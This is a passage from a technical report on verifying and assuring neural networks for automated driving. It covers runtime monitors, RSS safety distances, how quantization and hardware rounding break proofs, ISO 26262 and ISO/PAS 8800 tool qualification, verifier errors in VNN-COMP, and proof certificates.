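The monitor depended on the detector in both its successes and its misses. In one scenario, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected the loss because it had already tracked that person. If the detector had never reported the pedestrian, the monitor would have had nothing to track. In the two failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian this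 way, but a car on the road has no way to check whether an object is really a pedestrian.

Supplying a runtime monitor with the values in its safety formulas is harder than evaluating the formulas quickly. *SENTIL* (2026) reports on a monitor that evaluated 60 formulas 85 times a second during two hours of real driving, never missed a deadline, and found 23 violations. According to *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), however, safety rules refer to distances and speeds, while the monitor receives only images. The paper proposes training and calibrating a predictor for these quantities. The monitor is then partly a learned component, so ordinary ISO 26262 verification no longer covers all of it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends envelopes for components that nobody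 can fully verify, but adds that a monitor is valid only if the representations it reads are correct.

### Does a provable rule make driving too cautious?

Critics object that provable safety rules must assume the worst case, and that a car following such rules would be useless in traffic. In the RSS example, raising the lead car's assumed braking from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the required following distance from 43 to 48 metres. If the lead car could stop instantly, the distance would be 68 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) concedes that assuming the hardest braking any vehicle can achieve would be safe but not very useful, and would worsen traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values.

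With such values, the following distance is not extreme. At 20 m/s, 43 metres is a gap of 2.2 seconds, close to the minimum of about 2 seconds that Pek gives for German law.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small parts, each with its own values and its own proof. If the car can count on braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road, it needs a gap of only 24 metres. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car recognises which part it is in. If it mistakes a wet road for a dry one and can brake at only 4 m/s², it may hit the lead car at about 45 km/h.

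Pek measured how often his checker would intervene. He recorded four drives in afternoon traffic in and around Munich and ran the software on the recordings afterwards, treating the human driver's current input as the plan. On the drive with the most interventions, the checker refused 101 of 6,157 plans in 21 minutes, or 1.6%. Pek reviewed each refusal:

| Reason | Refusals | Justified |
|---|---|---|
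| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High measurement uncertainty | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Optimisation software failed to find a path | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The 1.6% rate means almost five refusals a minute on average, more than half of them unjustified. Unjustified refusals can amount to ghost braking, which affects safety as well as comfort. In the longest intervention, which was unjustified, the car would have slowed from 49 to 32 km/h in under two seconds.

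In a driving simulator, 31 people compared adaptive cruise control with and without the checker. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five critical scenarios and more comfortable in three. However, the ordinary cruise control was a weak baseline because it ignored vehicles that cut in.

Most of the unjustified refusals came from missing rules and software problems, which engineers can fix. Adding right-of-way rules would remove up to 33 of the 54, because the checker would no longer account for other drivers turning across the car's path when they must yield. But the proof would then also depend on those drivers yielding, which some will not do.

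## Does the proof still hold for the network that runs in the vehicle?

A proof about a trained network applies to the vehicle only if the vehicle computes the same function, and it usually doesn't. Most verifiers analyse the network as a function on real numbers, but the vehicle runs a converted version in low-precision arithmetic, often on a specialised chip.

### What changes on the way into the car

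Running a large network with 32-bit numbers takes a lot of memory, energy and time. Engineers therefore convert it before they install it, and their software tools make further changes:

| Change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The converter rounds weights and internal values to small integers | With steps of 0.1, the weight 0.515 becomes 0.5 |
| Merged layers | The converter combines a layer with a scaling step that follows it | If that step multiplies by 0.7, rounding 0.515 before the merge gives 0.35, and rounding after it gives 0.4 |
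| Reordered arithmetic | The program adds long sums in a different order | In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 |
| Compiler output | The compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step | With two-digit numbers, 1.2 × 1.3 − 1.5 gives 0.06 if the chip rounds once and 0.1 if it rounds the product first |
| Accelerator chip | The chip applies its own rounding rule | 2.7 becomes 3 on a chip that rounds to the nearest integer and 2 on one that drops the fraction |

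The last four changes would have no effect if the network computed with real numbers. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) report in *QEBVerif* that Tesla's driving chip stores all of a network's data and weights as 8-bit integers.

### A decision lost to rounding

Suppose a car brakes when this score is positive:

0.515·x₁ − 0.485·x₂

At the input (1, 1), the original network's score is 0.03, so the car brakes. Rounding the weights to steps of 0.1 changes the score to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the car does not brake. A proof that the original score is positive at (1, 1) is still correct, but it does not apply to the rounded network that runs in the car.

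Finer steps preserve the decision. With steps of 1/128, which 8-bit integers allow for weights between −1 and 1, the two weights become 66/128 and 62/128, and the score is 4/128, or about 0.031. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, so for inputs between 0 and 1 it changes this score by at most one step. The margin of 0.03 is larger than a step of 1/128 (about 0.008) but smaller than a step of 0.1.

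A real neuron may add up 1,000 products instead of two. With the same steps, the rounding errors could total 3.9 in the worst case, but if they are random they mostly cancel and come to about 0.07. This helps explain why quantized networks usually stay accurate on test images even though a worst-case proof is hard to carry over to them.

Quantization also limits the range of values. If an unsigned 8-bit number uses six bits for the fraction, the largest value is 255/64, about 3.98, and the chip replaces anything larger with that maximum.

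Hardware faults can also change the weights. In the usual 8-bit format, flipping the first bit of 66 gives −62, which changes the score at (1, 1) from 0.031 to −0.97. A proof about the weights applies to the running network only if the memory holds them correctly. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes random hardware errors of AI elements, so the assurance argument needs separate evidence that the memory is protected, for example by error-correcting codes.

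### More bits do not always help

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that a network need not approach its original behaviour steadily as the number of bits grows. In one example, the number 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one bit for the fraction, 0.25 with two bits and 0.375 with three. If the network's decision depends on whether the value exceeds 0.3, the answer is right with one bit, wrong with two and right again with three.

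They then trained a network with 890 neurons to recognise handwritten digits and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They checked whether changes of one or two grey levels per pixel could alter the label. For 244 images they got an answer at every precision. Reluplex had proved the original network robust on 223 of these:

| Bits | Correct on unaltered images | Images out of 223 on which robustness was lost |
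|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 61 |
| 7 | 91.8% | 16 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 7 |
| 9 | 94.3% | 1 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 1 |

Most of the 61 proofs lost at 6 bits probably failed because of ordinary mistakes, since the 6-bit network mislabels 27% of the unaltered images. At 8 bits, 3% of the proofs no longer held, and nothing in the original proofs shows which ones. Some images were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10.

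Accuracy tests can miss such changes. In another experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed how much the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The largest possible change grew from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits, while the average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6.

### When floating-point rounding breaks a proof

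A network that keeps its 32-bit numbers can also differ from the function in the proof. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The program rounds this sum to 2²⁴, so the order of the additions matters in the table above. A chip that adds in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so the same image can produce slightly different scores.

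Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can correctly bound the real-number result and still fail to bound the output of the running program. All the verifiers they tested had this problem. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve it, because it only makes the analysis of the real-number function more precise. Interval arithmetic can bound the program's result, but only if the verifier also accounts for which order of additions gives the lowest or highest value.

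The effect of rounding error on the proof depends on the margin by which the property holds. A single 32-bit floating-point operation has a relative error of at most about 6 in 100 million, which would not affect a margin of 0.03 in a short sum. The risk is greater when the margin is close to zero or when large numbers cancel, and it is most serious when someone may have tampered with the network.

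### What the standards ask for

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lets engineers test software units on hardware other than the vehicle's. If they do, they must analyse how the compiled code differs from the source code and how the test environment differs from the target environment, and use this analysis to specify further tests on the target. The rule covers tests, but a proof computed on a server about a real-valued model also raises the question of whether the result holds on the target.

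ISO/PAS 8800 covers the subject in Annex G.7, on the target execution environment. In the August 2024 draft, ISO divides it into four parts:

- G.7.1: demonstrating safety in the target environment
- G.7.2: optimising the parameters and architecture
- G.7.3: knowledge distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one
- G.7.4: analysing the differences

Like Annexes C and F, Annex G is informative in the version that ISO published.

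Quantization and merged layers belong under G.7.2. Distillation changes the network more, because the smaller network has entirely new weights. A proof about the larger network does not apply to it, so engineers have to verify the smaller network from scratch.

### Verifying the deployed arithmetic

The most direct remedy is to verify the integer network itself. Giacobbe and colleagues did this by translating every multiplication, shift and rounding into constraints on individual bits and checking them with an SMT solver. Half of the 8-bit problems took longer than 3 hours and 41 minutes, and each extra bit of precision roughly doubled the time. For a network with 2,238 neurons, they could check the 6-bit version but not the 7-bit one.

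Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made verifying quantized networks up to 1,000 times faster. They also argued that the problem is harder in principle than verifying real-valued networks, and proved that it is PSPACE-hard. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are harder than any in NP.

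Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that this result requires two conditions. The property must be in a logic that can refer to individual bits, and the number of bits must be a separate input to the problem. Specifying "1,000,000 bits" takes a few characters, but writing down a counterexample in that format takes at least a million bits.

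The network in a car already has a fixed number format, such as 8 bits. Verifying such a network is NP-complete, as it is for real numbers, so theory gives no reason to prefer verifying the real-valued model. In practice, however, the linear methods in most verifiers handle an 8-bit ReLU badly, because it is a staircase with up to 256 levels instead of two straight pieces.

Integer arithmetic also has the advantage that sums are exact in any order unless they overflow. The product of two 8-bit numbers needs at most 16 bits, and adding 1,000 such products needs about 10 more, so the total fits in 32 bits. Szász and colleagues suggest that fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers, could make verification sound for the deployed network.

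*Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) describes controllers that suit this approach. After training, the only floating-point operation left is converting the input to integers, and even that can be removed because sensor readings typically arrive as integers. The chip rescales values between layers with stored thresholds and computes the final output with a lookup table. A verifier could treat the whole controller as an integer program.

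The verifier must still use the chip's rounding rule. Giacobbe and colleagues drop the fraction in their main model, while other researchers round to the nearest integer, and a proof for one rule does not apply to the other. If engineers use the right rule, then with this remedy the difference analysis under ISO 26262 has to cover only the compiler and the hardware. The remedy could also provide strong evidence under G.7.1.

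### Bounding the difference

Engineers can instead keep the proof about the original network and prove that the quantized one stays close to it. Suppose no output of the quantized network differs from the original's by more than δ. If the original's score for "pedestrian" exceeds every other score by more than 2δ throughout the input set, the quantized network also labels every input in the set "pedestrian".

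Zhang and colleagues built QEBVerif, a tool that bounds how far the rounded network's outputs can differ from the original's. It tracks the difference layer by layer and uses mixed-integer programming if the resulting bound is too loose. In a small example with nine possible inputs, the largest difference is 0.067, so a margin above 0.134 in the original network would be enough for the proof to still hold. If only the weights were rounded, and not the internal values, the largest difference would be 0.044. They tested the tool on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, at 4 to 10 bits.

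For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues bound only the score of the predicted class. Rounding can also raise a competing score, so to guarantee that the label stays the same, engineers would need a bound for each of the other classes too.

The newest method comes from Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*. They use zonotopes with extra constraints and handle rounding and clamping in a single step. They compared it with the more precise version of QEBVerif's first stage, without the mixed-integer programming, on ten ACAS Xu networks around one input. The table gives the average width of the bounds over 6, 8 and 10 bits:

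| Permitted change in each input | Debbas and colleagues | QEBVerif, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 112 | 74 |
| 0.102 | 706 | 435 |

The new bounds are much tighter for small input sets, but both methods give very loose bounds for large ones. At a change of 0.074, the new method's bounds are almost the same at 6 and 10 bits, although four extra bits make the rounding steps 16 times finer. The bounds therefore no longer measure rounding error. Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks separately and then subtract the results, so part of the width of the bounds is the range of the outputs themselves. Interval arithmetic similarly gives x − x a nonzero width when x is a range of values.

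Of the four remedies, a bound on the difference comes closest to the analysis of differences that ISO 26262 and G.7.4 call for. It is realistic for a small controller with a comfortable margin. For a pedestrian detector with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, neither method has been shown to produce a useful bound.

### Tracing the generated code

Both remedies describe an integer network on paper, which a code generator and a compiler still have to turn into instructions. For the braking example, the generated C code could be a single line:

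score = 66\*x1 − 62\*x2

A reviewer can trace each constant to a weight, and a conventional verification tool can prove that the calculation never overflows. An optimising compiler might rewrite the line as 4\*x1 + 62\*(x1 − x2). This gives the same result in integer arithmetic without overflow, but may not in floating point. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. This addresses the part of the ISO 26262 rule about source and compiled code.

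Accelerators make tracing much harder. Their compilers may merge layers and split the work among many processing units, so there may be no block of instructions that corresponds to a given layer. Engineers can sometimes turn off these optimisations, but the network then runs more slowly.

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) criticises researchers for mostly verifying models on servers and desktop computers, because the guarantees can fail when the models run on other hardware. It considers the known workarounds, including heavily quantized networks and exact arithmetic, far too inefficient for practical use. That seems right for exact arithmetic but too pessimistic for integer networks, since cars already run 8-bit ones.

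### Comparing both versions in tests

In a back-to-back test, engineers run the original network and the deployed one on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Part 6 of ISO 26262 highly recommends this method at ASIL C and D, where it applies. If the deployed network runs on the vehicle's own chip, the test covers every change in the first table at once, including compiler errors. The method fits both G.7.1 and G.7.4.

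Testing the rounded network can miss rare failures. If x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding the weights to steps of 0.1 changes the braking decision for 2.9% of inputs. A test with 100 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. With steps of 1/128, the share falls to 0.12%, and a test with 100 random inputs has an 89% chance of finding none.

Testers can do better by choosing inputs with a small margin. With steps of 1/128, the decision can change only where the original score is within about 0.008 of zero, so testing other inputs cannot reveal a change. For large networks, nobody has a comparably tight limit, and *Lazy Arithmetic* notes that engineers lack a principled way to identify the inputs most sensitive to quantization. Searching for attacks is only a partial substitute, since the search Giacobbe and colleagues tried missed attacks on about a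 tenth of the images on which their 7-bit network was vulnerable.

For a small controller, engineers can verify the integer version, trace the code, and confirm on the chip that the outputs match exactly. A detector is too large for the first two steps, and checking that outputs match on test images does not extend a robustness proof to the untested images around them. Probabilistic methods avoid part of this problem if engineers collect the samples on the vehicle's chip, because the resulting guarantee then includes the effects of quantization, the compiler and the hardware.

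## Can an assessor rely on the verification tool?

A verifier can report a property as proved when the property is false. Such a mistake is easy to overlook because it looks like the result the engineers hoped for. For small networks, a separate program can check each proof, so the assessor does not have to trust the verifier. For larger networks, the assessor usually has only the verifier's result and its past record.

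### How ISO 26262 classifies tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires developers to evaluate the software tools they use in safety work, such as compilers and test programs. The rating depends on how they use the tool, so the same tool can get different ratings in different projects.

Developers first rate the tool impact (TI). It is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected, and TI1 if neither can happen. They then rate the tool error detection (TD), which is their confidence that they would prevent or notice the malfunction. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 anything lower. The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

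| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1, developers may use the tool as it is. At TCL2 and TCL3, they must qualify it by collecting evidence that it is fit for this use. Part 8 lists four ways to do so. At TCL3 and ASIL C or D, it highly recommends validating the tool against its requirements and choosing a tool whose supplier developed it under a safety standard. It only recommends the other two, experience from past use and an evaluation of the supplier's development process.

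Suppose a verifier proves that a small braking controller meets a requirement, and the engineers skip the tests for that requirement. If the proof is false, a faulty controller goes into the car, so the impact is TI2. No later step looks for that fault, so the detection rating is TD3 and the verifier is at TCL3, the most demanding level. Other uses give lower levels:

| Use of the verifier | Likely level | Reason |
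|---|---|---|
| Extra search for counterexamples, with all tests still run | TCL1 | No safety claim depends on what the verifier fails to find |
| "Proved" alongside the usual tests | TCL2 or TCL3 | Tests catch gross errors but can miss rare violations |
| "Proved" instead of tests | TCL3 | Nothing else would reveal a false proof |
| "Proved" instead of tests, with a separate check of every proof | TCL1 | The check would reveal a false proof, so the checking program needs the scrutiny |

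### Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools. It is in the main text, so it can set requirements. The August 2024 draft has separate headings for frameworks and tools and adds principles for training and evaluating models with data.

A verifier fits best under the heading for tools that support the AI safety life cycle, but the part on frameworks is also relevant. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN does its calculations in PyTorch, which many engineers also use to train networks. If PyTorch computed a layer wrongly, the same error could affect the network, its tests and the proof.

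### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP gives the best public record of verifiers' mistakes. In the main track of 2026, five of the 13 tools had no incorrect results: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright. The other eight did:

| Tool | Incorrect results | "Proved" verdicts accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 |
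| ACT | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 |

These figures overstate the number of false proofs because they include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate is an early prototype that received no credit for any counterexample, so most of its 955 errors are probably of this kind. Such errors waste time but do not make a network look safe. NNV's 41 errors on the YOLO benchmark in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) cannot be false proofs, because no tool found a valid counterexample there.

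NeuralSAT's record is more worrying. It made 86 of its 94 errors on the language-processing benchmark, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every case. Their results show that the property was false in at least 58 of those 86 cases, so some of these errors may be false proofs.

The figures can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they reject a "proved" verdict only if some tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox uses an unsound method, yet it received credit for nine proofs on a benchmark with image generators. The leading tools proved eight, and no tool found a counterexample to the ninth.

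One benchmark avoids this problem because its properties come from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. CORA made one mistake and SuperSimple made 14.

Rounding can make it unclear whether a tool's answer is correct. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfied the limits exactly in a fixed version of the software that runs the network.

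### Networks with hidden counterexamples

In 2023 Marabou reported every vision transformer case in the competition as proved. The mistake came to light only later because no tool had found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) aims to catch such errors using networks built with known counterexamples that verifiers would struggle to find.

They started with random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and gave each a label. For half of the inputs, they chose a second point near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to label that point wrongly while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region. This worked only if each training step included attacks from many earlier rounds. When they used only the newest attack, they got no hidden counterexamples.

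They then attacked each network far more intensively than verifiers usually do, and kept only the planted points that the attacks missed. This left 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. They also included 260 ordinary cases so that developers could not assume every property was false. In two networks they examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network labels correctly.

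Any "proved" verdict on one of the 206 cases is an error. With 100 seconds per case, the verifiers gave these results:

| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on how it splits the problem | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on how it splits the problem | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with smooth activations, two vision transformers |
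| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | None |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use the same software library to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average within the window. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it returned wrong bounds without a warning when that was not so. Its developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

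Asking for a second verifier would not have protected an assessor here. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have agreed on false proofs, and PyRAT left all the average-pooling cases undecided.

A clean result on this benchmark is also weak evidence of soundness. A verifier that rarely reaches a verdict passes easily. Even for a verifier that decided all 206 cases correctly, the 95% upper bound on the rate of false proofs would be 1.4%, and that bound would apply only to networks like these. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately inserted errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One error shrank the bounds, and on four of the networks the benchmark exposed it only when the bounds were at least 26% too narrow. Another made the verifiers skip random parts of the problem, and the benchmark exposed it only when they skipped at least 38% of the new parts at each step.

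*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a set of such cases, all with counterexamples. The 2026 set mixed true and false properties. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the 60 cases in that set correctly, and the other was its only error in the competition. NeuralSAT made eight errors.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, and a proof certificate makes a "proved" verdict checkable too. The verifier records each step of its proof in the certificate, and a small separate program, the proof checker, confirms each one.

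The network from the hand-worked proof shows what a certificate contains. Its output is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, and the property is y > 0.15. The certificate must show that y ≤ 0.15 is impossible. The first ReLU is always active, so the certificate needs only one split, on the second:

- **Second ReLU active.** Adding up the network's equations gives y − 2x₂ = 0. If y is at most 0.15 and x₂ at least 0.1, the left side is at most −0.05, so it cannot be zero.
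- **Second ReLU inactive.** The equations give y − x₁ − x₂ = 0, and the left side is at most 0.15 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.15.

The certificate gives a multiplier for each equation in each case. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints of a case contradict one another. The verifier must find the splits and the multipliers, which may take hours. The checker only confirms that the cases cover everything, adds up the multiplied equations and inserts the bounds.

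Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou and tested them on ACAS Xu. Marabou proved 113 properties, and the certificates contained a total of 1.46 million cases. The checker rejected 77 of them, spread over 16 proofs. A more exact solver then confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so every verdict was correct despite errors in some of the written reasoning.

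Writing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than finding the proofs. But the team had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record their proof steps, and the 5.7% probably leaves out the extra time Marabou needed without them. Marabou also simplified each problem before it started recording, so checking a certificate would not catch an error in that step.

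Proof size is a bigger obstacle than time. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) measured an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers per ACAS Xu proof. Of 180 runs, 57 exceeded 16 GB of memory. Much of each proof is unnecessary because Marabou records every bound it derives, even those not used in the final argument. Their method traces each contradiction back to the bounds used to derive it and deletes the rest. It also drops a bound if the contradiction holds without it.

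On ACAS Xu, the method shortened the proofs by about 80% and cut the average checking time from 66 to about 8 seconds. With the simplest version of the method, no run exceeded the memory limit, and the number of completed proofs rose from 82 to 107. Another 29 runs reached the five-hour time limit. Across six benchmarks, the best version removed 37% to 82% of each proof on average and added 7% to 20% to the running time.

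The largest network in these tests has 1,750 ReLUs, and Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark that their version of Marabou could reasonably handle. A pedestrian detector is far too large for this method. Better engineering will help, but no method can produce short certificates for every network unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

### Who checks the checker?

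With a certificate, the assessor relies on the checker instead of the verifier. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that its rounding and possible programming errors raised the same doubts about the checker as about the verifier. But a checker is simple enough to verify formally, while *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) considers this generally infeasible for a whole verifier.

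*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot affect its answer, but its developers were still verifying it in 2023. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls the finished program the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and adds that solvers with probabilistic guarantees, the most promising kind for full-size detectors, still lack certificates.

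Researchers are also building verifiers inside proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical argument. *TorchLean* (2026) contains a proof in the Lean proof assistant that interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, is sound. Researchers are still rebuilding the full search of α,β-CROWN in Lean.

A proof assistant can also combine a result about a network with a proof about the vehicle. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) presents a way to do this in several provers. In Imandra, the network is an unknown function, and the verifier's result about it is an axiom, which the prover accepts without proof. If the verifier is wrong, the theorem about the vehicle is still logically valid but does not apply to the real network. The paper leaves importing certificates that Imandra can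 check to future work.

A checked certificate also doesn't show that the verifier interpreted the property as the engineer intended. Until 2026, the competition's property format had no precise syntax. Each tool had its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with standard parsers for several programming languages. An assessor still has to confirm that the network and property in the certificate match those in the safety argument.

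### Qualified tools for ordinary code

For conventional software, a car maker can often buy a tool together with its supporting evidence. In NVIDIA's SPARK process, AdaCore provides this evidence for the Ada tools at TCL2 and TCL3. Developers also follow the tools' safety manual and run a program that searches the code for constructs affected by known tool problems. A similar list of known problems for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have warned engineers about the average-pooling error once someone had found it.

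Universities and public research institutes developed 12 of the 13 neural network verifiers entered in VNN-COMP 2026, and an unaffiliated developer wrote the other. So a car maker that wants to use one of them at TCL3 would probably have to organise the qualification itself.

Past use would be hard to cite as evidence because the programs change quickly, and experience with one version does not carry over to another under Part 8. For example, the α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version only for reproducing the competition results and directs users to the main version. The competition record is therefore not direct evidence about the version that engineers would run.

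Validation is more promising. The hidden counterexamples and the 3-SAT problems provide test cases with known answers, and a car maker could add cases that use the same layer types and sizes as its own network. For a small controller, qualifying a formally verified certificate checker would take much less work than qualifying the verifier, and the evidence would remain valid when the verifier changes. VNN-COMP's organisers have a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply certificates for their "proved" verdicts.
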